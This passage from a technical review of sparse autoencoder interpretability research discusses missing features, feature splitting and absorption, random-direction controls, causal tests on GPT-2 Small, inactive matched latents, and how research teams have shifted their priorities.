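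We can't convert the unexplained variance into a share of missing features. The rarest half of the features in the second dataset by Korznikov and colleagues account for less than 1% of the variance, so a dictionary could miss 1,600 features and still explain 99% of it. The unexplained variance might also include structure that is not made of sparse directions, and would then overstate how many features are missing.

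Some studies measure what a dictionary misses by its effect on the model's computation. Shi and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which ten million latents replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model. About 39% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through the latents' errors. In a related study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

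### Splitting, absorption and disagreement between runs

Features can also be hard to count because of feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Shi and colleagues give the example of an apostrophe latent that split into latents for different contexts.

The narrower latents might be real features that the smaller dictionary had merged, but splitting can also occur when there are no finer features to find. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) noticed that autoencoders tended to split what seemed to be one concept, and they reproduced the effect in toy models. Shi and colleagues report a case with only two true features in which the split dictionary scored better on the objective.

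A larger dictionary can also worsen absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one. In SAEBench, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction but worsened absorption in every design except Matryoshka. A larger dictionary may therefore find more rare features but detect common ones less reliably.

Two autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different directions if they start from different random values, as Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). Both sets of directions could still correspond to real features if the model has far more features than each dictionary has latents.

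Dictionaries tend to learn frequent features first, though, so two accurate dictionaries should at least both contain those. Some studies that Shi and colleagues review found that different runs recovered the same subspaces but different directions within them, as PCA does with the pentagon.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues also examined whether the usual tests can distinguish a trained dictionary from a mostly random one. They trained autoencoders with about 74,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three controls that each restricted one set of vectors and trained everything else. The first control kept the dictionary directions fixed at random values, and the second did the same with the reading vectors. The third let each dictionary direction move, but only while its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at or above 0.8.

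The controls scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. The table gives other results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, 1 latent | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near their start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random dictionary directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
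| Random reading vectors | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the paper's abstract, the controls score 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on RAVEL, while the trained autoencoders score 0.72 on both. The control scores come from the best control on each test, and no single control did that well on both. The control with random dictionary directions scored 0.55 on RAVEL, where an intervention that did nothing would score about 0.5. Across several layers and models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

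The control that keeps each direction near its random start could also have learned a lot about the features within that limit. A vector that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that start. This is a strong match in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

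Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum cosine of 0.95, which reduces the possible match to 0.31. Probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the RAVEL score from 0.73 to 0.68.

Automated interpretability and sparse probing examine when a latent activates, which depends on its reading vector. In the control with random dictionary directions, the reading vectors were still trained. A good score on either test is therefore little evidence that the dictionary directions are right.

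Random reading vectors are a stricter control for those two tests. They reach a probing accuracy of 0.64, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because the test picks the most useful of about 74,000 latents. So a substantial part of a trained dictionary's score on this test may come from its size.

A test can also fail by giving a correct dictionary a low score. In one SAEBench test, researchers switch off latents to remove an unwanted correlation from a classifier. Shi and colleagues report that Chanin's perfect reference dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on this test.

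### A causal test that separates them

Before Korznikov and colleagues ran their controls, Makelov and colleagues found evidence that trained directions do matter. They used the names task on GPT-2 Small, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They described each prompt by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

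One supervised dictionary has a vector for each value of an attribute, such as "the other name is Mary". Each vector is the average activation over prompts with that value minus the average over all prompts. This dictionary serves as a standard for what an autoencoder could achieve.

They then tried to change one attribute by editing only a few latents. A successful edit has the same effect on the model as replacing the activation with one from a prompt where the attribute differs. Some autoencoders trained on prompts from this task did about as well as the supervised dictionary. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders with dictionary directions fixed at their random starting values did markedly worse.

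We expect this test to be harder to pass with random directions, because building a specific change out of them takes many latents and the test allows only a few. But the test covers only one task with three attributes, chosen because earlier work had shown that the model uses them, so it doesn't estimate how many other features a dictionary recovers.

### Matching directions that never activate

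In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether a latent with the right direction is also active when its feature is present. Bal used the toy model by Elhage and colleagues with 32 features and a width of eight, which represented 22 of the features. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the model's activations.

In the better autoencoder, each of the 22 features matched a latent with an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9. For two features, however, the matched latent never activated on 500 inputs containing the feature. Both features belonged to opposite pairs, and because the matching rule ignored the sign of the cosine, it matched each one to the latent for its opposite. That latent points in almost exactly the opposite direction to the feature, and it can't represent the feature because its activation can't be negative.

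Forcing that latent to a negative value produced the missing feature in the output. A researcher could therefore use the latent to steer the model but not to monitor the feature. The dictionary might also contain another latent that points in the feature's direction and activates, since the rule kept only the closest match.

Bal deliberately made a second autoencoder worse, and 17 of its 22 matches were inactive. The abstract says these features had passed the usual 0.9 cutoff, but Bal's results show that only about 11% of the 22 features passed it in autoencoders with this setting. When Bal repeated the experiment with a more reproducible procedure, 18 features passed, and three of their latents were inactive. The rerun is better evidence of how often a matching direction fails to activate.

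Bal also tested a public autoencoder for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts. Only seven concept directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with any latent, and one of the seven matching latents never activated for its concept. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, and the concept directions were estimated from a handful of sentences.

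### How the field has responded

Some researchers have moved away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, announcing that it was giving SAE research lower priority.

Korznikov and colleagues want better tests. They present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a rejection of autoencoders, and recommend training their three controls alongside every new autoencoder design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue for improving the autoencoders themselves, because even the best ones make errors on data that exactly fit the method's assumptions.

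Another approach is to decompose a model's weights, as VPD does. Shi and colleagues describe a test of VPD on a language model with 67 million parameters. The number of parts in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 as the number available varied by a factor of eight. By contrast, in transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for feed-forward blocks, the number of live latents grew with the size of the dictionary.

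A count that doesn't depend on the researcher's choice of size would clearly improve on dictionary learning, but VPD counts parts of the computation, not stored features. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts also drastically changed the model's output, so the decomposition is not yet reliable.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its goals. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a full account of a model's mechanisms had been hard to achieve and that the team would focus on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Methods that turn a model's internal activity into readable text have made more progress, and Anthropic now bases some of its production monitoring on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard.
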